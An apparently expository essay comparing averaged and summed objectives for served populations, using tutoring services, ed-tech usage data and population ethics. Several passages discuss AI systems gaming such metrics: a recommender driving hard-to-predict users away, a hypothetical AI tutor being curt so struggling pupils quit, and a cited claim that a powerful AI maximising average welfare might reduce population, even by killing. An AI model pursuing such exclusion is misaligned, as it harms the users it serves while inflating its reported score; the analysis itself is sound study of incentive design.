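# Averages, totals and membership: when an objective rewards excluding people and when it rewards adding them

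## Served populations, averages and totals

Funders and managers often judge a school, hospital, website or AI system by a single number for all the people it serves. The funder of a tutoring service for schoolchildren, for example, could judge it by average satisfaction per pupil or by the total hours pupils spend on it. The company that runs the service has some influence over who those pupils are, because it sets the price, chooses which schools to approach, and designs lessons that some children find easier to stick with than others. Average satisfaction goes up when a pupil who dislikes the lessons quits, and total hours go up when a new pupil joins and does ten minutes a week, so either number can improve without anyone learning more.

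Tutoring services publish both large totals and results per pupil. *Imagine a world where every learner thrives*, the annual report of the nonprofit teaching site Khan Academy, gives 8.1 billion minutes of learning for the 2024–25 school year and 104.9 million people who used the site for any length of time, or about 77 minutes each. Khan Academy also reports that students who put in 18 hours or more over the year learn about 20% more than expected. Only 1.6 million people did that in 2024–25, about 1.5% of the year's users.

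### Terms and formulas

The *served population* is everyone whose score enters the objective at a given time. A *score* is the number on record for one served person, such as satisfaction, survival or minutes of use. If a service has n people with scores s1, s2 and so on up to sn, the two objectives are:

Averaged objective: A = (s1 + s2 + … + sn) / n

Summed objective: T = s1 + s2 + … + sn = n × A

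A *membership incentive* is the change in an objective from adding or removing a person, apart from any change in how well people are served. Suppose four pupils rate their lessons 9, 8, 7 and 4. The average is 7 and the sum is 28. If the pupil who gave the 4 quits and the other ratings don't change, the average rises to 8 and the sum falls to 24. The membership incentive for that departure is therefore +1 if the objective is the average and −4 if it is the sum. The rise in the average is a *composition effect*, which is a change in an average caused by who is counted, without a change in anyone's score.

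Two more quantities matter for what a membership change is worth. The *zero level* is the score at which adding a person leaves a summed objective unchanged. For hours of use it is simply zero hours. For satisfaction it depends on the scale, since on a scale from 1 to 10 even a pupil who hates the lessons adds a point to the sum. Subtract 5 from every rating and the same pupil now pulls the sum down, while the averages of any two groups keep their order. (The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology*, makes the corresponding point about well-being: totals are well-defined only once someone has chosen a zero.)

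The *unserved level* is how well a person would fare without the service. Neither formula includes it. The average is 8 whether the pupil who quit found a better tutor or none.

Who belongs to the served population can be unclear, because some people with access to a service never use it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI platform that teaches reading to elementary pupils. Control pupils were assigned to work on it alone, while others had a human tutor beside them for encouragement. All the control pupils had access and time set aside, but only 60.7% in one school district and 53.3% in the other ever used the platform. Average use was 2.18 and 5.23 minutes a week, or 13.2 and 25.8 minutes when counting only the weeks in which a pupil used it.

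The paper's results section gives the 2 to 5 minutes as averages for the whole control group, but its abstract gives them as averages for only the pupils who used the platform. If the results section is right, pupils who ever used the platform averaged about 3.6 and 9.8 minutes a week. The pupils who logged on were more likely to be high achievers and less likely to receive special education, so the average reading score would probably be higher for users alone than for everybody with access, even if the platform had taught them nothing.

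Vendors' studies often count only the heaviest users. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024), Laurence Holt looked at a Khan Academy study of 99 school districts. The study found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, equivalent to several months of extra schooling, among students who used the program as recommended. Those students were 4.7% of the total, and the average excluded the other 95% even though they were still in the service.

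### When the two objectives agree

Suppose the service must choose between two lesson plans and will have the same n pupils under both. Each plan's average is its sum divided by n, so the plan with the higher sum also has the higher average, and a tie in one is a tie in the other. The averaged and summed objectives therefore put any number of plans in the same order, and a manager with a fixed list of pupils can use either.

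This only works if both objectives use the same score. The funder in the opening case was choosing between average *satisfaction* and total *hours*, which can move in opposite directions even in a classroom that nobody joins or leaves. Longer drills, for instance, might add hours and annoy the pupils. Average satisfaction and average hours would diverge there too, so the disagreement comes from what is measured, not from dividing by n. To isolate the effect of averaging or summing, one has to compare average hours with total hours, or average satisfaction with total satisfaction.

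The result holds whenever the number of people is fixed, even if the people themselves change. Suppose the service has 30 places and a waiting list. Replacing a pupil who rates the lessons 4 with one who will rate them 9 raises the sum by 5 and the average by a sixth of a point. So a summed objective can also reward turning someone away, if places are scarce and someone with a higher score is waiting.

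Average and total objectives can rank options differently only when the options serve different numbers of people. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, compares a world of 100 people at well-being level 10 with a world of 200 people at level 5. Both worlds have a total of 1,000, but the first has twice the average. Adding one more person at level 5 to the larger world gives it the higher total, while its average stays at half that of the smaller world.

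The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick pointed out in *Methods of Ethics* that this matters to utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about as much happiness as possible. He observed that people can to some extent influence how many others will exist, and asked what a utilitarian should do with that influence. If more people can live at the same average happiness, and that average is positive, then a larger population is better. But if extra people would lower the average, one has to weigh the happiness they gain against the happiness everyone else loses. Sidgwick wrote that this point had "never been formally noticed", and that economists of the school of Malthus, who worried about overpopulation, often seemed to assume that the best population was the one with the highest average. His own answer was to let the population grow until the number of people multiplied by their average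 happiness (n × A, the summed objective) reaches its maximum.

The *average view* holds that one population is better than another if its well-being per person is higher, and the *total view* holds that it is better if its sum of well-being is higher. Sidgwick did not spell out that the two views agree when the number of people is fixed. Kalle Grill (2023) notes in *The Sum of Averages* that maximising the average and maximising the total then lead to the same recommendations, and Greaves treats the two as equivalent in that case. Both views face serious objections. One is that neither gives any weight to equality, and this objection applies even when the number of people is fixed.

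### How a system can influence membership

A tutoring service does not bring pupils into existence, but its operator has plenty of other ways to change how many it serves and which ones:

- Admission. The operator can set an entry test, sell only to certain schools, or sign up whole districts at once. Khan Academy reached nearly 1.5 million students through partnerships with 795 US school districts in 2024–25, 52% more than the year before.
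- Price. Charging more keeps some people out and charging nothing brings people in. Nearly half the users of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, were teachers who got it for free, with Microsoft's support, in more than 70 countries.
- Quality of service to some groups. Lessons can suit some pupils so much better than others that the others drift away, without any rule against them. Holt passes on a classroom observation by the education researcher Stacy Marple. A maths program told a seventh-grader to "isolate the variable" and offered no way to look up what "isolate" meant. In another classroom the program deducted points from students who watched its explanatory videos, so few of them did.
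- Refusal. A tutor, human or software, can decline a particular question or a particular pupil after enrolment. Enough refusals amount to a rejection.
- Referral. The service can send a pupil elsewhere, say to a specialist in dyslexia. This may be the best thing for the pupil or a polite way of losing a low score, and only the unserved level distinguishes the two.
- Making people leave or stay. *Retention* means users staying with a service and *churn* means users leaving it. A tedious cancellation page lowers churn and an irritating tutor raises it. For AI products, *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that developers often have a commercial interest in keeping users engaged while they also control the system's training, its persona, its memory and the thresholds at which it intervenes.

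These overlap, and some are much easier to notice than others. An entry test is a written rule that a parent can challenge. A program that explains things poorly to weak readers leaves no such record, and its effect on membership may be mistaken for a lack of motivation among the pupils.

How much influence a service has is an empirical question, and the software may have less than its designers would like. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, from NSSA, a tutoring research group at Stanford, cites a study of 181,000 students with access to a supplementary maths platform. Some 41% never logged on, and teachers, schools and districts accounted for 57% of the variation in use. In the reading trials, Robinson and colleagues found that human tutors raised weekly use by about one minute in one district and 4.4 in the other, but found no evidence that they raised the share of pupils who ever used the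 platform. Because membership stayed roughly the same, the extra minutes raised both the average and the total, which creates no incentive to add or exclude people.

### Rewarding exclusion and pursuing it

If average satisfaction rises when a struggling pupil leaves, an objective based on that average rewards exclusion. This follows from how the average is calculated, even if nobody ever acts on it. Whether a particular tutoring system pursues exclusion depends on what the system does, which can't be determined from the formula alone.

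*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies machine-learning systems that change their own incoming data, for example by changing who their users are. It calls an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve measured performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learning system if, given enough capacity and training, the system would learn the behaviour more often than by chance. It is *pursued* if the system behaves that way.

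Their example is a recommender system that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. If some types of user are harder to predict than others, driving those users away would improve accuracy, so there is an incentive to do it. That incentive may stay hidden from an algorithm that gets no information about how its recommendations affect who comes back. It may still be revealed to an *outer loop*, a process that selects among trained models by their measured results. One such process is an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and keeps the better performer. Even then the system might not pursue the incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which recommendations put people off, or because another way of improving accuracy works better.

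People also leave when there is no incentive to exclude them. Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, and that it may still occur incidentally. Marple, for example, guessed that the designers of the maths programs had unintentionally fitted them to high achievers. A falling number of weak pupils is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that a system is pursuing exclusion.

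When a trained system does drive people out, a further question is what it is aiming at. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward) do not in general end up seeking the reward itself. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe a system as having a motivation for X when it favours actions that it believes will lead to X. They offer this as a way to predict behaviour and make no claim about the system's internal workings. Several motivations can fit the same training record, and a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that these can lead to very different behaviour once the system is in use.

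Suppose two AI tutors are curt with pupils who ask the same question three times, and both have high average satisfaction because those pupils quit. The first is curt because it seeks a high average and has worked out that these pupils lower it. The second picked up the habit in training, where curt replies coincided with good scores. The operator then starts counting every pupil who quits as a zero in the average. If the first tutor knows about the change, it has a reason to become patient, while the second will stay curt until somebody retrains it.

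## What adding or removing one person does to each objective

Removing a pupil raises a tutoring service's average score if the pupil scores below that average, and raises its total score if the pupil scores below zero. The two objectives conflict only over pupils who score between zero and the average.

### The two thresholds

Suppose a service has n pupils with an average score of A, so that their scores add up to nA. A newcomer with score w joins, and nobody else's score changes. The average is now (nA + w) / (n + 1), and subtracting the old average leaves:

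Change in the average = (w − A) / (n + 1)

So the average rises if the newcomer scores above it and falls if the newcomer scores below it. For the sum, let c be the zero level. Each pupil contributes their score minus c, which makes the summed objective T = n × (A − c), or n × A when c is 0. A newcomer contributes one more term:

Change in the sum = w − c

When a pupil with score w leaves, the average changes by (A − w) / (n − 1) and the sum changes by c − w.

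If the average A is above the zero level c, a newcomer who scores above A raises both the average and the sum, one who scores below c lowers both, and one who scores between them raises the sum but lowers the average. If A is below c, a newcomer between them raises the average but lowers the sum. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) gives the example of two people with well-being levels of 6 and −14. Their average is −4, so by the average view, adding a third person at −2 is an improvement, even though −2 represents a life not worth living.

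Broome (1996) points out in *The Welfare Economics of Population* that one can raise an average in two ways, by making existing people better off or by adding people who will be above the average. A service can also raise its average by losing people who are below it. Adding or removing people can therefore change an average, although Broome suspects that many economists use averages because they want to make people better off and have no interest in how many people there are.

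The change in the average also shrinks as the service grows, because the formula divides by n + 1. In a service with a million pupils, no single departure matters much. A policy that drives off a fixed *share* of pupils is different. If a share p of the pupils leaves, and their own average is m, the overall average rises by p(A − m) / (1 − p), and n drops out. Losing the 1% of pupils who score 5 points below average adds about 0.05 points whether the service has a thousand pupils or a million. (The differences w − A and w − c also appear as slopes when engineers train an AI system by small adjustments.)

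### Five pupils

Suppose five pupils rate their lessons 9, 7, 5, 2 and −3 on a scale from −10 to 10. The table shows what happens if they leave one at a time, from the lowest rating up, and the others' ratings don't change.

| Ratings of the remaining pupils | Average | Sum, zero level 0 | Sum, zero level 5 | Sum, zero level −4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9, 7, 5, 2, −3 | 4 | 20 | −5 | 40 |
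| 9, 7, 5, 2 | 5.75 | 23 | 3 | 39 |
| 9, 7, 5 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| 9, 7 | 8 | 16 | 6 | 24 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 13 |

At the start, only two pupils are below the average of 4, and the pupil who gave a 5 raises it. Once those two leave, the average is 7 and the pupil who gave a 5 lowers it. When that pupil leaves too, the pupil who gave a 7 is below the new average. Each departure raises the average again, until only one pupil is left, or several if they tie for the top score.

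With a zero level of 0, the sum's threshold stays at 0 no matter who has left. Removing the unhappiest pupil raises the sum by 3 to its peak of 23 with four pupils, and every further departure lowers it. The result is the same when pupils are added instead. If the service starts with only the happiest pupil and has the other four on a waiting list, the sum rewards admitting three of them and the average rewards admitting none.

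An average gives no weight to the number of people itself. Blackorby and colleagues note that the average view ranks a single person above a population of any size whose members are all equally well off, if that person is even slightly better off than they are.

The average's threshold depends on who else is in the group, so moving a pupil from one group to another can raise both groups' averages. Suppose one branch of the service has pupils who gave 9, 7 and 5, and another has pupils who gave 4 and 2. Moving the pupil who gave 5 to the second branch raises the first branch's average from 7 to 8 and the second's from 3 to about 3.7. No pupil is any happier, and the sum over both branches stays at 27.

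### Choosing the zero level

Shifting every rating by the same amount changes w − c but not w − A, so it can reverse what the summed objective rewards without changing what the averaged one rewards. The last two columns of the table show the same five pupils after subtracting 5 from every rating (a zero level of 5) and after adding 4 (a zero level of −4). The sum is highest with two or three pupils in the first case and with all five in the second. A survey designer's choice to count "neutral" as 0 or as 5 may therefore determine whom the service has a reason to keep.

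In population ethics the zero point of well-being usually has a meaning. Broome sets it at the well-being of someone who spends their whole life in a coma and has no experiences. Critical-level theories, which Greaves describes as variants of the total view, subtract a constant, usually a positive one, from each person's well-being, which gives the formula n × (A − c) again. Adding a person then counts as an improvement only if their well-being is above that constant.

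If an objective sets the zero point of utility in the wrong place, a planner following it may have no aversion to people dying. *Verification Results for Age-Structured Models of Economic-Epidemics Dynamics* (2020) models a planner who weighs consumption and freedom of movement against deaths from an epidemic. To avoid this problem, the model gives dead people a utility of 0 and requires the utility of living people to be positive.

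Many scores that services record can't be negative. Minutes of use start at 0, and star ratings usually start at 1. If the operator adds these up and subtracts nothing per person, then w − c is never below zero, and losing a pupil never raises the sum unless it affects the other pupils. The average of the same scores can still rise when a pupil leaves. If Khan Academy counted only the users who spend at least 18 hours a year on it, its average would rise from about 77 minutes to 1,080 or more, while total minutes could only fall.

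If each person has a cost, a sum can again reward removing people. Suppose serving a pupil for a year costs the operator as much as 30 minutes of use is worth. The objective is then total minutes minus 30 for each pupil, which is a sum with a zero level of 30. It rises when a pupil who uses the service for 10 minutes a year leaves.

One could also set each pupil's zero at the level they would have without the lessons. The sum then measures the total benefit of the lessons, and adding a pupil raises it exactly when the lessons leave that pupil better off. But an average of these benefits would still reward excluding pupils who benefit less than the others. A pupil who gains 2 points lowers the average if the others gain 5 each.

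In a large service, the average and total objectives differ mostly in the zero from which they measure each person's score. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that when a large enough group is unaffected by a choice, the average view ranks the options as a critical-level theory would, with the critical level set at that group's average. Suppose the existing pupils average 4, and the service can add either one pupil who will score 9 or ten who will score 5. Measured from a zero of 4, the single pupil adds 5 and the ten together add 10. By their formula, the averaged objective favours the ten if there are more than eight existing pupils and the single high scorer if there are fewer.

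### When a newcomer affects everyone else

So far, nobody's score has depended on who else is in the service. In practice a new pupil may take up the tutor's time or make the lessons livelier. Let E be the total change in the existing pupils' scores when the newcomer joins. The new sum of scores is nA + E + w, so E simply joins w in both formulas:

Change in the average = (w + E − A) / (n + 1)

Change in the sum = w + E − c

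Ord (2014), in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, describes both rules for populations. On the total view, people should be added until the next person's own well-being no longer makes up for the net loss they cause everyone else. On the average view, additions should usually stop sooner, when the next person would lower the average, either through their own low well-being or through their effect on others.

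Crowding can make adding a pupil lower both the average and the sum, even if that pupil would otherwise raise both. Suppose the four pupils who gave 9, 7, 5 and 2 share one tutor, and a fifth who would give an 8 wants to join. With no crowding, the newcomer raises the average from 5.75 to 6.2 and the sum from 23 to 31. If the tutor's divided attention lowers the four pupils' scores by 1 point each, then E is −4 and w + E is 4. The sum still rises, to 27, but the average falls to 5.4. If it lowers their scores by 2.5 points each, the sum falls too, to 21, although the newcomer is happier than three of the four were before.

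A person with a low score can still raise the average by raising other people's scores. Suppose the pupil who gave a −3 asks questions that the other four are too shy to ask, and that without those questions each of the four would rate the lessons 2 points lower. If this pupil leaves, the average falls from 4 to 3.75 and the sum falls from 20 to 15. Both objectives therefore reward keeping a pupil who dislikes the lessons, even if that pupil would be better off elsewhere.

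A member also helps the others by sharing a fixed cost. Suppose the pupils split a fee that lowers their total satisfaction by 10 points, however many of them there are. If we remove pupils from the bottom as before, the average after the fee goes from 2 to 3.25, 3.67, 3 and finally −1, so it peaks with three pupils instead of one. The sum still peaks with four, because the fee takes the same 10 points off every total. A worker-run firm with a fixed rent faces a similar calculation when it considers taking on another member.

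Even very small effects on others matter in a large service. With 100,000 existing pupils, a newcomer who scores 5 points below the average still raises it if their presence raises everyone else's score by more than 0.00005 points. Likewise, a newcomer who scores 5 points above the average lowers it if their presence reduces everyone else's score by more than that. Ord contrasts hammers, each of which benefits one user, with songs, which can benefit everybody who wants to hear them. An hour with a human tutor is more like a hammer, and a recorded lesson is more like a song. If the service uses pupils' mistakes to improve the lesson, even a pupil who hates it may be helping thousands of others.

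### Between the average and the sum

A funder who cares about both quality and reach might want an objective that rises with both the average and the sum. Any such objective has an admission threshold between c and A. If A is above c, a newcomer who scores exactly A leaves the average unchanged and raises the sum, so the objective goes up. A newcomer who scores exactly c leaves the sum unchanged and lowers the average, so the objective goes down. Blackorby and colleagues use similar reasoning to prove that when a population's average well-being is negative, an objective that rises with both must sometimes reward adding people whose lives are not worth living.

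A simple family of objectives between the two is n^a × A, where a is between 0 and 1 inclusive. Setting a to 0 gives the average, and setting it to 1 gives the sum with a zero level of 0. When the scores add up to a positive number, n^a × A equals T^a × A^(1 − a), so a is the weight on the sum and 1 − a is the weight on the average.

To find the admission threshold, set the objective before the newcomer joins equal to the objective afterwards:

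n^a × A = (n + 1)^a × (nA + w) / (n + 1)

Solving for w gives:

w = [(n + 1) × (n / (n + 1))^a − n] × A

For large n, (n / (n + 1))^a is close to 1 − a / (n + 1), which makes the bracket close to 1 − a. So when A is positive, the threshold is about (1 − a)A. If a is one half and the average is 6, a newcomer has to score about 3. The approximation is decent even for small groups. With four pupils and a at one half, the exact value of the bracket is 0.47, compared with the approximate value of 0.5.

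For the five pupils, √n × A (a = 1/2) starts at 8.9. As pupils leave one at a time, lowest first, it goes to 11.5, 12.1, 11.3 and 9, so it is highest when three remain. The best number is one pupil if a is below about 0.17, two up to about 0.33, three up to about 0.68, and four above that.

The exponent also determines how many more people are needed to make up for a lower average. If the average halves, the sum stays the same with twice as many people. Keeping the objective the same takes four times as many people when a is one half and sixteen times as many when a is one quarter. When a is 0, no number is enough.

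These objectives come from population ethics. In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) set out principles that give additional people more value when the population is small than when it is large. In *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) credit Hurka with the idea of variable-value principles and Yew-Kwang Ng with a fully specified version in 1986. Ng's version, number-dampened utilitarianism, multiplies average well-being by a function of population size that never decreases as the population grows. In *What should we do about future generations?*, Ng (1989) defends a number-dampened total as a compromise but recommends the ordinary total for impartial comparisons.

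Hurka's proposal uses a function that levels off, unlike n^a. Blackorby and colleagues give an example in which the multiplier is 1 for one person, 2 for two, 2.6 for three, and 3 for four or more. The threshold for admitting another person is then 0 when there is one person, 31% of the average when there are two, 47% when there are three, and the full average from four people on. A service judged this way would have an incentive to recruit at first and to exclude as it grew. Blackorby and colleagues object that someone has to decide which numbers count as small and which as large, and they see no good way to decide this for humanity. An operator might find it easier if, for example, it needs 500 pupils to cover its costs.

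The choice of zero level affects every objective in this family except the pure average, because the formula multiplies A by a factor that depends on n. Bossert and colleagues allow a reference level, c, other than zero. Applying this here means replacing A with A − c, which makes the threshold approximately a × c + (1 − a) × A. The threshold therefore moves from A to c as a goes from 0 to 1. When A is below c, these objectives reward some additions that the sum would penalise. To fix this, Hurka suggested using the dampened objective when the average is positive and the plain sum otherwise, which Blackorby and colleagues call the restricted version.

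*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same exponent to describe what a very powerful AI might maximise on humanity's behalf. It argues that with the exponent at 0, the AI would prefer a small population, which could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing". The formula alone doesn't establish this, because if everybody has the same score and nobody crowds anyone else, the average is the same at every population size. The AI would have a reason to reduce the population only if scores were unequal or people lowered each other's scores, though both would probably be true in a world with limited resources.

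### Medians and minimums

Some services report a median, which is the middle score, or the mean of the middle two if the number of people is even. A median also tends to rise when someone below it leaves, but it makes little difference how far below it they were. The five pupils have a median of 5, which rises to 6 if either the pupil who gave a −3 or the one who gave a 2 leaves. The average rises by 1.75 in the first case and only 0.5 in the second. A median therefore gives an operator less reason to single out the unhappiest pupils, but also less reason to help them, since raising the −3 to a 4 would leave the median at 5.

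Under a minimum, the service's score is that of its worst-off pupil. If the list of pupils is fixed, the operator has a strong reason to help that pupil, and *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that an AI maximising a minimum would redistribute from rich to poor until everyone was equally well off. If membership can change, a minimum also rewards removing the worst-off pupil. Removing the worst-off of the five pupils one at a time raises the minimum from −3 to 2, then 5, 7 and 9. Admitting someone can't raise it unless the newcomer helps the others.

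Giving extra weight to low scores can also mean that a newcomer needs a very high score to improve the outcome. Tarsney and Thomas examine a view that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person just below them. Suppose that fraction and the weight of the lowest score are both one half. The pupils who gave 2, 5, 7 and 9 then have a weighted total of about 3.69. Adding a pupil who gives a 4 lowers the total to 3.34, because the newcomer pushes the three happier pupils up a rank and halves their weights. Tarsney and Thomas find that in large populations, adding anyone worse off than the best-off existing person will often make the outcome worse.

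## How the two objectives compare with average and total utilitarianism

Only some versions of the average view are open to the common objection that it recommends killing people who are less happy than average, since their deaths would raise the average. The average happiness of a tutoring service's pupils rises in the same way when the unhappiest pupil leaves. The differences between versions of the average view therefore also matter to anyone choosing a metric for a service.

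### Several ways to average

Happiness varies across people and over time, so a theory that averages has to specify what it averages over, and in what order. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, distinguishes six theories and thinks two of them are closest to what philosophers usually have in mind. The one he calls A1 adds up the happiness in each person's life and then averages over all the lives ever lived. A2 takes the average happiness of everyone alive at each moment and then adds up those averages over time. (The total view sums over both people and times, so the order makes no difference to it.)

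Hurka imagines a world in which almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where the best anyone does today is 10, but one person enjoys only 900. A2 implies that killing this person would be better, because the average would then be higher at every later moment. A1 does not imply this, because its denominator includes people who have died, and an early death only reduces the total happiness in that person's life.

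For example, suppose the world has ten people who would all live through the same 80 years, nine of them at 1,000 units a year and one at 900. The value of this history is 79,200 under both A1 and A2. If the less happy person dies at 40, the value rises to 79,600 under A2 but falls to 75,600 under A1.

Hurka lists several writers, including Robert Nozick and Peter Singer, who raised the killing objection to average utilitarianism while treating it as a single theory. He allows that they may have meant a theory that counts only people and times from now on, since some theories of that kind also favour killing. An operator judged on next quarter's figures is in a similar position, because a pupil who quits the day before the quarter starts is never counted in the denominator, even if the metric still counts everyone who leaves later.

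Two more of Hurka's theories average over time as well as over people. A3 averages the happiness within each life and then averages over lives, and A4 averages over the people alive at each moment and then over moments. (A5 and A6 sum over people and average over time. Hurka thinks they are probably the least attractive of the six.)

A service can build its metric in any of the first four ways. Suppose four pupils enrol for a ten-week term and rate their lessons every week. The first gives 9 every week, the second 8 and the third 7. The fourth gives 6 for the first five weeks and would give 2 for the last five.

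| Theory | Corresponding metric | Fourth pupil stays | Fourth pupil quits after week 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Each pupil's total for the term, averaged over everyone ever enrolled | 70 | 67.5 |
| A2 | Average over current pupils each week, added up over the term | 70 | 77.5 |
| A3 | Each pupil's average rating while enrolled, averaged over everyone ever enrolled | 7 | 7.5 |
| A4 | Average over current pupils each week, averaged over the term | 7 | 7.75 |

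Three of the four metrics improve when the pupil quits. A2 and A4 improve because the pupil drops out of the weekly averages. A3 still counts the pupil, but at 6 instead of 4, because the bad weeks never happen. Hurka gives a parallel case for A3, in which someone has enjoyed 1,000 units a year so far and would enjoy 900 a year from now on. A3 is higher if this person is killed now, because their lifetime average then stays at 1,000.

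A daily average over current users corresponds to A2 if the operator adds up the daily averages, or to A4 if the operator averages them. A2 and A4 always rank options the same way over a fixed number of days. An average over everyone ever served corresponds to A1, as long as each person's score is a running total.

Even A1 can reward a departure, because it depends on which rating counts as zero. If the operator subtracts 5 from every rating, the fourth pupil's last five weeks count as −3 each, and A1 rises from 20 to 23.75 if that pupil quits before them.

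A1 also does nothing for applicants. Hurka imagines that lives up to now have contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, and that a change in the climate will reduce this to 90,000 for future lives. A1 then requires people to stop having children, although the children would be extremely happy. Similarly, a service whose first pupils loved it would have a reason to turn away new pupils who would like it slightly less, even if the first pupils left years ago. Population ethicists call the general problem the Egyptology objection, because if the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether it is good to have a child today depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

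A2 avoids this, because a future with nobody in it adds nothing to the sum of averages. But it ranks a long enough history in which people are barely happy above a shorter one in which they are extremely happy.

### Early deaths and early exits

Grill, who defends a version of the average view, argues that the early-death objection fails if one averages lifetime well-being. A person whose well-being is below average usually still gains from living longer, so an early death lowers both their lifetime well-being and the average. When more life would be bad for someone overall, Grill thinks it intuitive that an earlier death would be better, but he adds that this does not mean anyone should cause it. Blackorby and colleagues also apply population principles only to complete histories, because the average view applied to a single period implies that people below the average should be painlessly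 killed.

Grill's own proposal is to average the lifetime well-being of the people born in each year and add up those averages. He rejects a variant that counts each life in every year the person is alive, because it can favor an earlier death that makes one person worse off and helps nobody. In his example, one person lives to 80 with a lifetime well-being of 90. The other either lives to 80 with a lifetime well-being of 50 or dies at 70 with 48. If both live to 80, the average is 70 in each year and the sum is 5,600. If the second person dies at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the last ten, and the sum rises to 5,730.

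Counting each life only in the year of death has a similar flaw, since dying earlier moves the life into a different year's average. Grouping lives by year of birth avoids this, because birth is the only point in a life that the timing of death can't affect. Similarly, a service can group pupils by the month they enrolled and keep them in that group whatever happens afterwards. An average taken from exit surveys would group them by the month they left, so the operator could improve its figures by changing when people leave.

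Enrolment groups can still mislead if the operator controls when people join. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, show that Grill's view can rank one outcome above another even if the same people exist in both and all of them are worse off in the higher-ranked one. Suppose two pupils who would score 9 and 5 enrol in spring and one who would score 1 enrols in autumn. The group averages are 7 and 1, which add up to 8. The operator then makes the pupil who would score 5 wait until autumn, and a staff cut lowers everybody's score by 1 point. The spring average is now 8 and the autumn average is 2, which add up to 10. The average and the total across all three pupils both fall.

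Hurka replied differently to the killing objection in *Value and population size*, in a passage that the blog post *Killing and Average Utility* (2010) quotes. He argued that a principle for comparing populations could never be an acceptable moral theory by itself, because it needs separate constraints, in particular one against killing existing people. So he concluded that philosophers should judge population principles only by cases where those constraints do not apply, meaning "increases and not decreases in the human population".

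The blog post objects that this would still make the natural death of a happy but below-average person good news, and that we would have to hope for "well-placed lightning strikes". It argues that such a death is bad in itself, and that averaging over whole lives counts it as bad without any added constraint.

I don't see how a service can escape the same objection by adding a rule. Even if the operator may not expel pupils for low ratings, the service's average still rises when a struggling pupil quits unprompted, so the operator has no reason to ask why the pupil left or try to win them back.

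The post also notes a problem with applying the total view moment by moment, because killing a person and replacing them with someone slightly happier would count as an improvement. It might not be an improvement over whole lives, since the first person's loss may outweigh the gain.

### The standard objection to each view

The average and total views each face at least one serious objection when applied to whole lives. For the total view, it is the *repugnant conclusion*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. As Greaves states it, the total view implies that for any population, however well off, there is a better one in which every life is at most barely worth living. For example, a thousand people at a well-being of 100 have a total of 100,000, while 200,000 people at a well-being of 1 have a total of 200,000. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly concludes that a very powerful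 AI that maximises total welfare would aim for the largest possible population of people with lives barely worth living.

The standard objection to the average view is the *sadistic conclusion*. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, defines this as the claim that it can be better to add people with negative well-being than people with positive well-being, even if nobody else is affected. Suppose ten people each have a well-being of 10. Adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 8.18, while adding thirty people at 5 lowers it to 6.25. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the one person, whose life is worse than no life at all, than to add thirty people with good lives.

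If ten people are at 10, adding thirty people at 8 lowers the average to 8.5, while adding one person at −1 lowers it to 9. The average view therefore ranks adding nobody first, adding the one person second and adding the thirty last, even though the thirty are not much worse off than the original ten.

Compromises between the two views can still rank adding a miserable person above adding people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius applies Ng's number-dampened formula to a single person at 100, with each extra person increasing the multiplier on average welfare by 0.9 times as much as the one before. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. Critical-level theories with a positive critical level have the same problem, because adding enough people with positive welfare slightly below that level counts as worse than adding a few miserable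 people.

Replacing the mean with the median doesn't help either. Wolff points out in *Mean, Mode and Median Utilitarianism* that maximizing the median would mean accepting any loss to people below it for a trivial gain to the person in the middle.

A tutoring service that maximizes its pupils' average rating could prefer admitting one pupil who will rate the lessons −10 to admitting thirty who will rate them 5. A service that maximizes the total would give up a thousand devoted pupils for a large enough number who like the lessons only slightly. How bad either choice is depends on what happens to the pupils left out.

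### Excluded users still exist

In population ethics, a person who doesn't join the population never exists. A pupil who leaves a tutoring service still exists, and may do better or worse without it. Average and total utilitarianism both count that pupil's welfare whether or not they leave, while a metric calculated only over the pupils served stops counting it.

Let N be the number of people who exist, including those who don't use the service. Someone joins who has well-being w when served and u when unserved, and E is the resulting change in everybody else's well-being. E now includes effects on people outside the service, such as those who pay for it. Then:

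Change in everyone's total = w + E − u

Change in everyone's average = (w + E − u) / N

N is the same whether or not the person joins, so the changes in the total and the average always have the same sign. Under both views, the service should therefore admit someone if doing so leaves people better off overall. If nobody else is affected, that means admitting anyone who is better off served than unserved.

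The service's objectives instead compare w + E with the existing users' average or with a fixed zero level. Either may be close to u for a particular person, but the formulas don't guarantee it.

The exact boundary of "everyone" also doesn't matter, as long as it includes all the people the decision affects. Including a million unaffected people makes the change in the average smaller but can't turn a rise into a fall. If the average covers only the people served, however, the operator can raise it by changing who is served.

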